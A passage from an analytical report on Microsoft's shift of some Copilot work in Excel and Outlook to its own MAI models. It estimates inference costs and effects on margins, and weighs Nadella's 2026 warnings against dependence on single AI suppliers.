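GPT is also an imperfect backup against this kind of risk, because OpenAI answers to the same government. According to Lawfare, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

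In late July, Suleyman gave geopolitics as one reason Microsoft might lose a model, and the withdrawal was a recent example. MAI would protect Microsoft if Anthropic raised its prices or ended their contract. It offers less protection against the US government, which can restrict Microsoft's models too. For now, MAI models may be safer from restriction because they are less capable than the ones the government has targeted. They will lose that advantage if Suleyman's team catches up with Anthropic.

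## How much do inference costs matter to Microsoft's margins?

Ordinary office software costs its maker almost nothing per use. A customer who totals a thousand columns a month in Excel costs Microsoft about as much as one who totals ten. With Copilot, every request adds to Microsoft's costs, while most companies still pay a fixed monthly price for each seat. Microsoft's monthly margin on a seat is roughly:

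margin per seat = price − (requests × tokens per request × cost per token) − other costs

Other costs include storage, support and the computers that run the harness.

A Copilot seat costs $30 a month or more, according to Sina's *微软FY26Q4财报一览* (2026), a Chinese summary of Microsoft's results. In July, OpenAI's list price for GPT-5.5 was $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, Wheatley reported. At that price, an Excel request in which the model reads 40,000 tokens and writes 3,000 would cost $0.20 for input and $0.09 for output, or $0.29 in total. The same request would cost a little over $0.04 on MAI-Code-1-Flash at its original prices of $0.75 and $4.50.

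| Requests per month | Cost on GPT-5.5 | Left from $30 | Cost on MAI-Code-1-Flash | Left from $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $5.80 | $24.20 | $0.87 | $29.13 |
| 100 | $29.00 | $1.00 | $4.35 | $25.65 |
| 400 | $116.00 | −$86.00 | $17.40 | $12.60 |

At list prices, an employee who sends GPT-5.5 more than about 100 requests a month, or five per working day, would cost Microsoft more than the seat brings in. Microsoft pays less than list price, so its actual break-even point is higher, but it still relies on revenue from light users to cover the cost of heavy ones.

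Copilot users are becoming more active. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) told investors that conversations per Copilot user had nearly doubled in a year. It also said that new customers now take days, rather than months, to reach the point where more than 80% of their users are active each month. Heavy users are more likely to renew, but at a fixed price their extra requests bring in no extra revenue.

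Agents use up the price of a seat much faster. A job that took the Excel agent 20 calls of this size would cost $5.80 on GPT-5.5 at list price, so a $30 seat would cover five jobs a month. The actual cost would be lower, since model makers usually discount input that repeats from one call to the next.

### Three ways to pay for the same request

If Claude answers, Microsoft pays Anthropic for the tokens. In July, Claude Fable 5 had a list price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At that price, the example request would cost $0.55. Microsoft presumably negotiated a discount, but neither company has published it. Microsoft 365 Copilot was also using other Claude models at the time, which may have cost less.

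When a GPT model handles the request, Microsoft runs it on its own hardware and pays only for the computing power or, by Wheatley's account, a heavily discounted price. Either way, the $0.29 list price overstates Microsoft's cost, because it has to cover OpenAI's research, staff and any profit as well as computing. If computing makes up half of the list price, the request costs Microsoft about 15 cents, and an MAI model would have to cost less than that to save money.

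An MAI model also runs on Microsoft's hardware, and the Excel version can use older chips. If computing again makes up half of the price, the request costs about two cents. But Microsoft also has to pay to train the model, and the training cost per request depends on how many requests the model handles. Suppose training and tuning cost $100 million, an invented figure. Spread over a year, that comes to $38 per request at 50,000 requests a week, or just over a cent at 150 million requests a week.

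On these assumptions, an MAI model that replaced GPT would need about 16 million requests a week to earn back its training cost in a year, or fewer than 4 million if it replaced Claude Fable 5 at list price. Excel doesn't have to provide all of that volume, because use by other products and outside customers can also help cover the cost.

| Model that answers | What Microsoft pays for | Public | Not public |
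|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Tokens bought from Anthropic | List price | Microsoft's discount |
| GPT | Chips and electricity | OpenAI's price for other customers | Computing cost per token; any fixed licence fee |
| MAI | Chips, electricity and training | Model size; Microsoft's price for customers | Computing cost per token; training cost; number of requests |

Savings in real use may be smaller than the first announcements suggest. In July, Microsoft said that MDASH, its security system with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, outperformed Anthropic's Mythos at half the cost. By October, MAI-Cyber was handling just over 40% of scans in what appears to be the same system, at 18% lower cost per scan, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That is still a worthwhile saving, and the two comparisons may use different baselines.

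### How many requests would make a difference?

Bloomberg reported "tens of thousands" of weekly prompts in Excel and Outlook, which could mean about 50,000. If each had instead been a single call to GPT-5.5 at list price, with 40,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens, they would have cost about $750,000 a year, or 0.15% of the $500 million a year that Microsoft was reportedly paying Anthropic in January. The table changes only the number of requests.

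| Requests per week | Yearly cost on GPT-5.5 at list price | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $0.75 million | Roughly the volume reported in July |
| 1 million | $15 million | |
| 33 million | $500 million | The reported yearly rate of spending on Anthropic |
| 245 million | $3.7 billion | One percentage point of Microsoft's gross margin |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering a product. Microsoft's revenue is running at about $370 billion a year, so one percentage point of gross margin is worth $3.7 billion a year. Saving that much would take about 245 million requests a week, or about eight for each of the 30 million Copilot seats, which is a lot but not impossible.

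The cost per request is much less certain than the arithmetic implies. At 20 calls per request, 12 million requests a week would cost $3.7 billion a year, but Microsoft's accounts rule out an average that high. In the three months to June, the part of the company that included Office had revenue of $37.8 billion and a gross margin of 81.5%, according to Sina, which leaves about $7 billion for all its direct costs. If each Copilot seat sent five requests a week at $5.80 each, those requests alone would have cost over $11 billion. At $0.29 each, they would have cost about $570 million, or 8% of the direct costs, which is at least plausible.

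### Microsoft's reported margins

Microsoft's gross margin fell slightly, to 67.2% in the June quarter, about a point and a half lower than a year earlier. Quartr's *Microsoft (MSFT) Q4 2026 earnings summary* gives a gross profit of $60.5 billion on revenue of $90 billion, and VectorShift, which summarizes earnings calls, puts the margin a year earlier at 69%. Sina also reported 67.2% but called it a fall of 3.4 points, which can't be right given the earlier margin. Sina also put revenue growth at 21%, when Microsoft reported 18%.

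The table compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. The December forecast comes from the revenue and cost ranges that AlphaSense lists.

| Quarter ending | Company gross margin | A year earlier | Microsoft Cloud gross margin | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 67% | 69% | 65% | 68% |
| September 2026 | 68% | 69% | 66% | 68% |
| December 2026 (forecast) | About 66% | 68% | About 65% | 67% |

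Microsoft Cloud includes both Azure and the online version of Office. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* shows that Microsoft Cloud's margin fell by about one percentage point a quarter from late 2025. The margin then recovered by one point in September.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, gave three reasons for the fall in margins in June. Azure, which has lower margins than Office, now makes up more of Microsoft's sales. Microsoft is spending heavily on AI infrastructure. Customers are also using its products more, which raises inference costs. Efficiency gains in Azure and Office made up for some of this. For September, she named only the growth of Azure as a cause of the lower Cloud margin, and said margins on individual products had improved.

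Sina reports that the Office segment's gross margin in the June quarter was 0.3 points lower than a year earlier, a difference of about $110 million on revenue of $37.8 billion. Microsoft attributed this slight fall to greater use of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The margin fell further in the segment that included Azure and GitHub, by 3.3 points to 57.1%, which cost Microsoft about $1.3 billion.

So Excel and Outlook belonged to a business whose margin had barely moved, though new Copilot subscriptions and more efficient software may have hidden a larger rise in inference costs. Even so, Microsoft was probably switching models in Excel to keep costs down before usage grew; it wasn't trying to rescue Office's profits.

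Costs were a bigger problem for GitHub Copilot. In the three months to March, direct costs in the Azure segment rose by $4.8 billion, or 47%. Microsoft attributed the increase to AI infrastructure and greater use of GitHub Copilot, but didn't say how much each contributed.

Outsiders can no longer compare Office with Azure in this way because Microsoft combined the two in September into one segment called Agents and Infra (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*). If Copilot's inference costs now start to reduce Office's margins, the published figures may not show it.

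Despite lower gross margins, Microsoft's operating margin rose slightly in both quarters, to 45% in June and 50% in September. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after research, sales and administration costs are also subtracted, and it rose because those costs grew more slowly than revenue. Microsoft also recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic in the June quarter, more than it would spend on Claude in six years at January's rate, but investment gains don't count towards either margin.

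### How much of this is inference?

Microsoft doesn't publish its inference costs, and they overlap with depreciation, which spreads the price of an asset over the years of its use. When Microsoft runs GPT or MAI, much of the cost of a request is a small share of the price of a chip it has already bought, and that chip depreciates even if nobody sends a request.

Depreciation is growing quickly. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital investment in the September quarter, about three-quarters of it on short-lived equipment, mainly processors. If Microsoft spreads this $34 billion over six years, that single quarter of purchases adds about $1.4 billion to costs every quarter, slightly more than the full effect of the Azure segment's lower margin in the June quarter. Microsoft will use some of the chips for research, whose costs it counts separately, and the rest should bring in revenue, but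 the inference savings in Excel are tiny compared with the added depreciation.

Replacing Claude with an MAI model cuts Microsoft's costs straight away, while replacing GPT saves some electricity and frees chips that Microsoft still has to pay for.

Switching from Claude to MAI models can also raise Microsoft's gross margin by more than it reduces total costs. Payments for Claude in Copilot reduce gross margin because they are a direct cost of delivering the product. Microsoft reports computing for research under operating expenses, which almost certainly include the cost of training MAI models. If Microsoft stopped paying Anthropic $500 million and spent an extra $500 million on training, its gross margin would rise while its total costs stayed the same.

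Since July 2026, Microsoft has spread the cost of its data centre buildings over 25 years instead of 15. For a $10 billion building, that reduces yearly depreciation from $667 million to $400 million. Hood expected a minimal benefit to operating income in the year to June 2027, so the change probably explains little of September's improvement.

### What a freed chip is worth

While Azure is short of capacity, Microsoft can earn money almost immediately from a chip that Copilot no longer needs. Hood told investors in July that efficiency gains were "quickly monetized". In the September quarter, better use of its AI chips let Microsoft give more capacity to customers of Foundry, where revenue more than tripled from a year earlier.

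At an assumed price of $2 an hour, a chip rented all year brings in about $17,500. If MAI models freed 10,000 chips, Microsoft could rent them out for an extra $175 million a year without buying anything. This is the best financial argument for replacing GPT, and it means the savings might appear as higher Azure revenue rather than in Copilot's own results.

Microsoft told investors that MAI models had cut the cost of AI chips by 89% for voice in Dynamics 365, its business software, and by up to 84% for images in PowerPoint. For Excel, Nadella said only that the MAI model ran at "significantly lower cost" than GPT-5.6.

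Microsoft can also free chips without changing models. Between the start of the year and July, it quadrupled the amount of Copilot work its hardware could do, and it added more than 50% to that in the next quarter. The first improvement cuts the chip time for each request by 75%, and the second cuts what is left by another third. Smaller models may account for some of this, but Microsoft also credits its own Maia chips, which run both OpenAI and MAI models, and changes to its software. If the cost of running GPT keeps falling at this rate, the savings from replacing it will shrink each quarter.

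The shortage also makes freed chips more valuable than usual. When an analyst asked what would happen if the industry had built too much, Hood answered that Microsoft could slow its purchases of processors, its largest capital cost. It can't return the ones it already has. If Microsoft had idle chips, moving a request from GPT to MAI would save little more than electricity until it next needed to buy more, though moving one from Claude would still save what Anthropic charges.

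Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Microsoft has strained to balance its partners' needs with those of its own models. Training MAI models adds to this strain, while using them to replace larger models relieves it. At the volume Bloomberg reported for Excel and Outlook, training the MAI models almost certainly used more chips than switching to them had freed.

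### Charging by use

Microsoft can also protect its margin by changing how it charges customers. In June 2026 it introduced usage-based billing in GitHub Copilot, so customers who use more now pay more. Microsoft said that GitHub Copilot's growing use had been reducing margins in the Azure segment, but that they improved during the quarter after the change. The new billing helped margins within weeks, while Microsoft AI will need years to replace most of what Copilot gets from GPT and Claude.

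Microsoft is also bringing usage-based billing to Office. It added this billing to Copilot Cowork in July. Millward reports that Microsoft switched it on by default from 1 December for Copilot Business, the version for companies with up to 300 seats. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, and the resellers who manage these accounts can change it or set it to zero. If a credit costs one cent, that limit is $40, more than the $30 price of a standard seat.

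Billing per request reduces Microsoft's reason to use MAI. On a fixed-price seat, Microsoft keeps everything it saves by choosing a cheaper model, but with per-request billing it may earn more from an expensive one. At a 20% markup, a Claude request that costs Microsoft $0.55 sells for $0.66 and earns 11 cents of profit, while an MAI request that costs four cents earns less than one cent. Microsoft could charge a higher markup on MAI, but that would shrink MAI's price advantage over other small models.

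A customer who insists on Claude Fable 5.2 and pays for every token isn't a problem for Microsoft's profits the way a heavy user on a fixed price is. This fits Hood's comment that Foundry had benefited in September from higher revenue per token, which suggests that customers were choosing more expensive models or paying higher prices.

Customers may not like the change. Hood expects office workers to adopt it more slowly than programmers have. In the spring, she said that usage-based pricing could make new orders less predictable in the short term, according to Barchart's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Microsoft’s Q1 Earnings Call*. A finance department can budget for 1,000 seats at $30 much more easily than for an unknown amount of usage. Nadella told investors in October that he didn't want customers to buy too much of either option, and that Microsoft was trying to teach them when the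 subscription was enough.

Fixed-price seats will probably remain important for that reason, and Microsoft can still lower the cost of serving them without anyone's approval. Copilot's Auto mode, which looks for the cheapest model that is good enough, now handles 90% of queries.

### Open-weight models as a cheaper alternative

The cheapest model that is good enough might not be one of Microsoft's. In July, the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, according to Wheatley. At those prices, the example request would cost two cents, compared with 29 cents on GPT-5.5, just over four cents on the MAI model Microsoft had put into Excel, and a little over one cent on the later version, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. These prices don't show which model would build the best spreadsheet.

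DeepSeek also releases the weights of its models, so Microsoft could run one on its own hardware without paying DeepSeek for each token. It could then train the model further on Excel's tests, as it did with MAI-Code-1-Flash. The costs would resemble those of using an MAI model, except that DeepSeek has already paid for the most expensive part of the training.

Some Microsoft customers have moved to open-weight models. *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* reports that Foundry's revenue from these models rose tenfold in a year, although Microsoft didn't say how small it was at the start. Wheatley writes that some American companies have switched to cheaper Chinese models despite security concerns.

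Those worries matter more for Copilot, because Microsoft would choose the model for its customers, and the model would read their emails and accounts. A company that controls the hardware can stop a model from sending data to its developer, but it is much harder to check how that developer trained it. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft wanted its own models to have a "clean lineage", so it could license them and let businesses train them further. Some banks and government agencies may refuse a Chinese model whatever it costs.

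The extra cost of training MAI models therefore pays for trust and control as well as lower running costs. Nadella aims to match leading models within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of their training cost. If open-weight models improve just as quickly, MAI may save Microsoft very little compared with models it could get for free. Microsoft has already used a free model once, building Decision-1.1 on one from Google, though that model is American and so avoids most of the objections to DeepSeek.

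## What has Nadella warned about, and does it apply to Microsoft?

While Microsoft was moving some of Copilot's work to its own models, Nadella was telling other companies not to depend too heavily on any AI supplier. He argued this in two essays, two interviews and an earnings call between 14 June and 29 July 2026. His claims changed during that time, and some are much easier to defend than others.

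### June: a few models and everyone else

Nadella published the first essay, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", on X on 14 June, twelve days after Microsoft presented its seven MAI models. He warned that a few AI models could absorb the expertise of companies in every industry and turn it into a commodity. An insurer, for example, might make its money by spotting false claims better than its rivals do. If every insurer can get the same skill from the same model, that advantage disappears, and the model's owner collects part of what the insurer used to earn. Nadella compared this to the outsourcing that hollowed out manufacturing towns.

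As a remedy, Nadella proposed that each company build a "learning loop", a system around the model that keeps what the company learns from using it. The insurer would store each claim, the model's assessment and what the investigator found. It could then use those records to test or train the next model, so changing suppliers wouldn't mean starting again. Nadella called the AI capability that a company builds this way "token capital", to go with the human capital of its staff.

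He wrote that both kinds of capital would grow together. e-Literate's *Satya Nadella’s Insights on the Future of Organic Intelligence (OI)* (2026) objects that once the loop has captured an investigator's method, the insurer can give it to cheaper staff. The insurer may then do to the investigator what Nadella fears the model makers will do to the insurer. The article proposes recording who contributed each idea, in a form that employees can take to their next job. Its author works for an organization that maintains standards for such records, but the objection holds even if these records wouldn't solve the problem.

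In the June essay, Nadella also predicted that if a few models took all the value, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". A week later he told The Wall Street Journal (*Microsoft’s Satya Nadella*) that the public wouldn't accept a few companies "doing all of the learning for the world". He also criticized AI companies for predicting the end of white-collar jobs while asking for enormous amounts of power for their data centres. Some coverage, such as The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build*, mixes the essay with the interview, while the Miami Herald's *Microsoft's CEO sends the AI industry a strong warning* keeps the quotations separate.

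Voters could turn against AI over jobs or electricity prices whether or not companies lose their expertise to model makers. The political warning also applies to Microsoft, which expects to spend about $170 billion on capital investment in 2026. A Microsoft spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that Nadella's campaign wasn't a "zero-sum game" and that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic would continue.

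### July: the reverse information paradox

Nadella's second essay, published on 12 July, begins with a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Suppose a chemist wants to sell a paint maker a formula for faster-drying paint. The paint maker can't judge the formula's value without seeing it, but once it has seen the formula, it has no need to pay. A patent helps because the chemist can show the formula and still stop others from using it.

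With AI, Nadella argued, the buyer is the one who risks giving information away. PPC Land (2026) quotes the essay at length, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model does a company's work better when it receives more of what the company knows.
2. The company therefore has to reveal its knowledge to get good results from a product it has already paid for.
3. Using the model creates more knowledge, which Nadella calls "exhaust". It includes prompts, the tools that agents use and, above all, the corrections people make when the model is wrong.
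4. The seller can learn from this exhaust, while the buyer learns very little about what the seller is learning.
5. The buyer therefore pays twice, in money and in know-how, and its disadvantage grows with use.

Suppose a lender uses a model to review farmers' loan applications. The model keeps rejecting people who are paid once a year, after the harvest, and the loan officers keep overruling it. Together, a thousand of these corrections show how the lender judges farmers, a method it may never have written down and that no rival could have bought.

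Nadella's version only partly reverses Arrow's. The chemist loses the sale, but the lender still has its method and loses exclusive use of it only if the supplier passes it on. Companies have long taken a similar risk with auditors, law firms and consultants, who may also work for their competitors, and have relied on confidentiality agreements for protection. The risk is greater with AI because one supplier can handle a vast number of conversations, and customers can't easily check whether it keeps its promises.

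poppastring, the personal blog of a Microsoft employee, compares AI with older software. When a company bought a copy of Word, Microsoft learned nothing about the contracts that the company wrote in it.

Nadella wanted a way to protect buyers of AI as patents protect inventors. He proposed a "trust boundary" around a company's data, tests, memory and any models it has trained, which nothing could cross without the company's consent. He also wanted companies to have the right to train their own models on the outputs of the models they pay for.

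### What can a supplier learn from its customers?

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Correcting a model doesn't change its parameters. The correction becomes part of the prompt for that conversation, and perhaps of a stored memory for that customer. The lender's method would reach a rival only if the supplier kept the corrections, had the right to train on them, and trained a model that learned the method and used it for other customers.

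Contracts can rule out the training. HubSpot, which makes marketing software, lets customers connect their sales records to Claude. According to PPC Land, HubSpot wrote in its documentation that Anthropic doesn't train on this data except in specific cases, such as when customers give feedback or opt in. HubSpot referred customers to their own Anthropic plans for the details, so the terms may differ between customers. OpenAI announced a similar default in March 2023 for data that developers send through its API.

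These promises weaken the most alarming version of Nadella's argument, in which a model maker trains on a company's secrets and sells the result to that company's competitors. But the exception for feedback matters, because Nadella worried most about corrections. If a loan officer types a correction into the conversation, the default presumably protects it. If the officer clicks a thumbs-down button and explains the mistake in the box that appears, the explanation may count as feedback, which the supplier can use for training, and many employees wouldn't know the difference.

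A supplier can also learn from customers without training on anything they write. If it sees that lenders are sending far more requests, it might decide to build a product for them. Nadella complained that AI companies reserve the right to learn from "customer usage and interaction data", wording that could cover much more than training. He didn't estimate how much companies lose this way or cite research that measured it.

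The investor Tunguz (2026) expects companies to demand that suppliers delete their data completely, because he doesn't think anonymizing it is reliable enough. Deletion would stop most of the leak, though a supplier would still need some records for billing.

Nadella's complaint about outputs is easier to verify. OpenAI and Anthropic ban distillation in their terms of service, according to The Decoder, mainly to stop Chinese AI companies from copying their models. Nadella called it "ironic" that companies that train on public data under fair use then restrict what others may learn from their models. Such a ban may prohibit the lender from training its own small model on the answers it has paid for. That would leave the lender worse off even if the supplier learns nothing from it.

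On the July earnings call, Nadella told investors that companies could train their own models because they already had "all the outputs" and "all the traces", the records of what an agent did. But a company can have those records without permission to train on them. In October he gave the example of Unilever, which had started with frontier models for tasks such as taking orders and then trained an MAI model on traces from its own system. He didn't explain what permission, if any, Unilever had needed from the makers of the frontier models.

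Microsoft asks its customers to accept the same kind of promise. After claims spread online that it was training AI on people's Word and Excel files, Microsoft said it doesn't use customer data from the Microsoft 365 apps to train large language models, according to ITPro's *Microsoft dismisses claims it’s using Word and Excel data to train AI*. Customers who trust that promise have no obvious reason to distrust similar terms from OpenAI or Anthropic, and for customers who trust none of these companies, moving the learning loop to Microsoft's cloud doesn't solve the problem.

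### Late July: survival and substitution

In a CNN interview broadcast on 26 July, Nadella said that companies should keep control of their prompts, context, memory and tools, according to Brandsit's *Nadella (Microsoft) warns against companies becoming dependent on a single AI provider*. His most extreme claim was that a firm without this control "will not remain a firm" because it has outsourced its thinking.

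This is hard to believe if taken literally. A plumbing business whose customers value its reliability won't collapse just because it writes all its quotes with ChatGPT. The claim is more plausible for a consultancy or a software company, which sells little besides what its staff know. Even for those firms, Nadella's July essay gives a reason to expect lower profits, but not a reason to expect them to disappear.

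Nadella had a different standard for consumers. He said that people who use a free service might reasonably give up some data in exchange, as they do with ad-funded services. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could Drive Themselves Out of Business*, reports that TechCrunch found this hypocritical. A free service does differ from a business contract, but employees blur the difference when they paste work documents into personal accounts.

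On the earnings call three days later, Nadella was more practical, telling investors that companies should keep the harness, memory and context separate from the model so they can replace any model. He said Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Microsoft's security assistant all work this way. He also cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as a reason to have several models, because one may refuse to help with a problem that another has caused.

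This advice would be sensible even if every supplier kept its customers' data private, because a supplier can still raise its prices or lose the right to offer a model, as Anthropic did in June. Some companies are already following this advice. Microsoft told investors in July that the number of customers building with models from more than one provider had grown fivefold since the start of the year. *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 29% of the traffic through a gateway run by Vercel, a company that hosts web applications.

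Building a learning loop is harder than adding a second supplier. A company needs people who can write good tests, collect the right records and train a model, and the July essay doesn't explain how a small business would manage that. Microsoft offers large customers some of those people. In July it launched Microsoft Frontier Co., which plans to place 6,000 engineers and industry experts inside customers' organizations.

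### Which warnings apply to Microsoft?

Nadella was addressing companies that buy AI. Microsoft buys it too, but on terms that hardly any other company has.

| | Microsoft | A typical business customer |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Owns the one behind Copilot | Uses a supplier's or builds its own |
| Records of AI use | Its own staff's, plus whatever its contracts let it use from Copilot customers | Its own staff's |
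| OpenAI's technology | Can run and adapt it under a licence through 2032 | Can use it, but not for distillation |
| Models it controls | MAI | Usually none, unless it trains an open-weight or licensed model |
| Computing | Owns or leases data centres | Usually rents from a cloud company |

The reverse information paradox barely applies to Microsoft's use of GPT. Microsoft runs the models on its own hardware, so OpenAI presumably doesn't see what Copilot users type. Microsoft also has the right that Nadella wants for everyone else. He told Stratechery that Microsoft had used OpenAI's technology to improve its own models.

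The warning fits Claude better, since Claude ran outside Microsoft's own systems when Microsoft added it to Copilot. The prompts it received contained customers' documents and probably also showed how Microsoft's harness instructs a model and divides up a job. Anthropic could use that information to improve its own Cowork, though its contract with Microsoft probably restricts this.

Microsoft itself faces the risk Nadella describes in his advice about replacing models. It has mostly followed that advice, except possibly with Copilot Cowork.

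In other respects, Microsoft is in the position of the seller in Nadella's warning. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* notes that Copilot reaches deep into companies' emails, files and chats, and that in a 2024 survey about half of the chief data officers had paused or limited its use over concerns about their data. Microsoft also learns from how people use its products. For example, feedback from GitHub Copilot users helped it improve its small programming model. This didn't require any customer to lose a secret, and customers got a better and cheaper model, but Microsoft owns the model that their corrections helped improve.

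The engineers at Microsoft Frontier Co. could learn even more. Microsoft tested the idea on more than 330 projects for 164 customers. An engineer who helps one bank automate its lending will presumably be better at helping the next, even if each bank's files stay with that bank.

Nadella's warnings leave out Microsoft's largest exposure, which is to OpenAI as a customer. A learning loop can protect a company against the loss of a supplier, but not against the loss of its biggest customer. Nadella seems aware of this exposure. On the October call, he told investors that "four customers who buy a lot of capacity" and a few quarters of growth were "not a business as far as I'm concerned", according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*.

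### Does the advice lead to Azure?

Most critics of the essays noticed that Microsoft sells what Nadella recommends. Javaid Sofi made the most detailed case in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. He argues that if models become interchangeable, profits and lock-in will move to the cloud services underneath them, where Microsoft is strong.

Sofi calls this strategy by its old name, "commoditize your complement". A complement is something that customers buy alongside a company's own product, such as fuel for a car. When fuel gets cheaper, people can spend more on the car. Microsoft benefited from this in the 1980s by licensing its MS-DOS operating system to any PC maker. The PC makers competed until their machines were cheap and similar, but the machines still needed an operating system, and Microsoft kept much of the profit.

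Suppose the lender would pay up to $100 a month for a system that reviews loan applications, and the system needs both a model and a cloud to run on. If only one model can do the job, its owner might charge $70, leaving at most $30 for the cloud company. If five models can do the job equally well, competition might push the price of a model down to $10, leaving $90 for the lender and the cloud company to divide. The lender will keep most of that $90 if switching to another cloud is easy. If switching is expensive, the cloud company can charge more.

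Sofi gives several reasons to think that switching cloud providers is expensive. A company that builds its data stores and agents in one cloud comes to depend on that provider's tools, and to leave, it may have to rebuild what it built and retrain staff. After a two-year investigation, Britain's competition regulator found that technical barriers, fees for taking data out and software licensing kept customers with their existing providers. Customers also have few alternatives, since Amazon has about 28% of the cloud market, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%.

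He also uses Nadella's own comparison with outsourcing to argue against him. According to a World Intellectual Property Organization study, Chinese workers received about 1% of the price of an iPhone 7, while Apple kept 42%. Apple didn't need to own the factory, because it controlled the design, the software and the relationship with the customer. If AI models become as replaceable as factories, the profits may go to whoever controls the rest of the system, which could be a cloud company.

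Microsoft's own statements support much of this. On the July call, an analyst asked how Microsoft, with its large exposure to the frontier laboratories, would benefit if customers moved to open and custom models. Amy Hood replied that demand for Azure was growing "no matter what model is chosen". Nadella's example of good practice was Levi Strauss, which uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to build more than 1,000 agents in Foundry. Levi's can make the two model makers compete for its business, but its agents run on Microsoft's platform either way. Nadella had also told companies to keep the harness separate from the model, and by October they could do so by renting Microsoft's own Copilot harness through Foundry.

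Azure is also a much bigger business than Copilot. It brought in more than $100 billion in the year to June 2026. At the list price of $30 a month, 30 million Copilot seats would bring in about $11 billion a year.

But the strategy fits Microsoft less neatly today than it did in the 1980s, because Microsoft now owns about a quarter of OpenAI and had no such stake in a leading PC maker then. If competition drives down the price of models, that stake loses value, Microsoft's 20% share of OpenAI's sales brings in less, and OpenAI may have trouble paying for all the Azure capacity it has ordered. Cheap models don't always help Azure either, since Hood told investors in October that Microsoft earns good margins on high-quality models.

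As Ojha concedes about the June essay in *Satya's Convenient Truth*, self-interest doesn't make the advice wrong. Sofi also accepts much of it, and agrees that a company that can switch models is less exposed to price rises and new terms. He writes that companies should keep their data and tests in portable formats, avoid tools that work with only one model, and try the alternatives often enough to know that they could switch. He wants them to treat their cloud provider the same way, by limiting their use of services that only one provider offers and keeping a second provider where practical.

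In the July essay, Nadella told companies to ask whether they could keep operating if they lost access to any one of their models. Many would find it harder to lose Azure, because replacing a model may take days or weeks of testing, while moving years of data and software can take far longer. Microsoft partly addresses this with its Sovereign Cloud, where customers can run models from the French company Mistral on systems they control, even with no outside connection. This gives customers more control over their data, but they would still depend on Microsoft's software.

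Sofi doubts that customers can fix this alone, since no single company can make its cloud provider easy to leave. The European Union's Data Act requires providers to remove obstacles to switching and, from January 2027, bars them from charging customers to take their data out. A lender leaving Azure would then avoid the fee, but it would still have to rebuild its agents elsewhere.

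## How do observers read the shift?

Most interpretations of the July change are based on very few facts. At least eight other publications repeated Bloomberg's story and credited it, but none seems to have had its own source for how many prompts had moved. Office Watch's *Microsoft quietly swaps the AI inside Excel and Outlook* warns that the story depends on one anonymous insider. Microsoft AI later confirmed the Excel part, but not the number of prompts.

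Some retellings exaggerated the change. In *Microsoft Deploys MAI Models To Cut Copilot Costs*, Lundy of Aragon Research, which sells advice to companies that buy technology, wrote that Microsoft had shifted "a significant portion" of its core office work to MAI. Tens of thousands of prompts a week can't be a significant portion of that work. Sunil (2026), in *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic models with its own AI in Excel, Outlook*, also listed the models in GitHub Copilot as replaced, although GitHub Copilot still offers GPT and Claude.

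### A cost cut on routine work

The most common view is that Microsoft wants to spend less on easy requests. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Moving to Internally Developed AI Models in Office Apps* expects small models to handle jobs such as email help and spreadsheet analysis without users noticing much difference. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Reportedly Transitioning to In-House AI Models* says it makes sense to start with Excel and Outlook because their needs are "more finite", though the move "feels a little early". Channel Insider's *Microsoft Shifts More AI Workloads to In-House MAI Models* (2026), written for IT resellers, also attributes the change to cost. Hess (2026), in *Microsoft starts swapping OpenAI and Anthropic models for its own in apps*, adds that the change strengthens Microsoft's position as an AI provider.

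If cost is the motive, Microsoft would probably move common requests to its own models first and keep frontier models for the rest. Microsoft AI described doing this in Excel and stressed that its model runs on older chips.

But saving money on Excel doesn't explain why Microsoft built a laboratory. At July's volume, the savings were probably under $1 million a year. A company that only wanted to cut costs could have used an open-weight model. IBTimes UK's *After Spending Billions on AI, Microsoft Wants to Commoditize It* mentions reports that Microsoft was considering DeepSeek's model for Copilot. Putting DeepSeek into Excel would have been much stronger evidence that Microsoft only wanted to cut costs. Microsoft used its own model instead, though customers' distrust of Chinese models could also explain that choice.

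### Bargaining power over suppliers

Lundy calls reliance on outside models a strategic weakness because suppliers can change their prices. He expects model makers to come under pressure as their largest customers build alternatives. Bloomberg similarly pointed out that Microsoft's discount from OpenAI won't last forever, and that Suleyman's team is trying to keep Microsoft from having to pay whatever the leading laboratories charge. In *Behind Microsoft's AI strategy to sharpen platform edge*, Gao (2026) sees Microsoft becoming a platform for many models, which would make it less dependent on any one of them.

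The best evidence of whether the threat of replacement worked would be the price Microsoft pays Anthropic per token, before and after MAI became available. If that price fell while Microsoft bought as much as before, the threat probably worked. Neither company has published the price, and there seem to be no reports of a change.

According to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 replaced Anthropic's Claude in July as the preferred model in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Copilot Chat and Cowork. Claude had become the default in several of those products only two months earlier. A supplier that can lose its place this quickly has a good reason to keep its prices down. Microsoft didn't need MAI to create this pressure, because two competing suppliers are enough. MAI would help most if both suppliers raised their prices at once.

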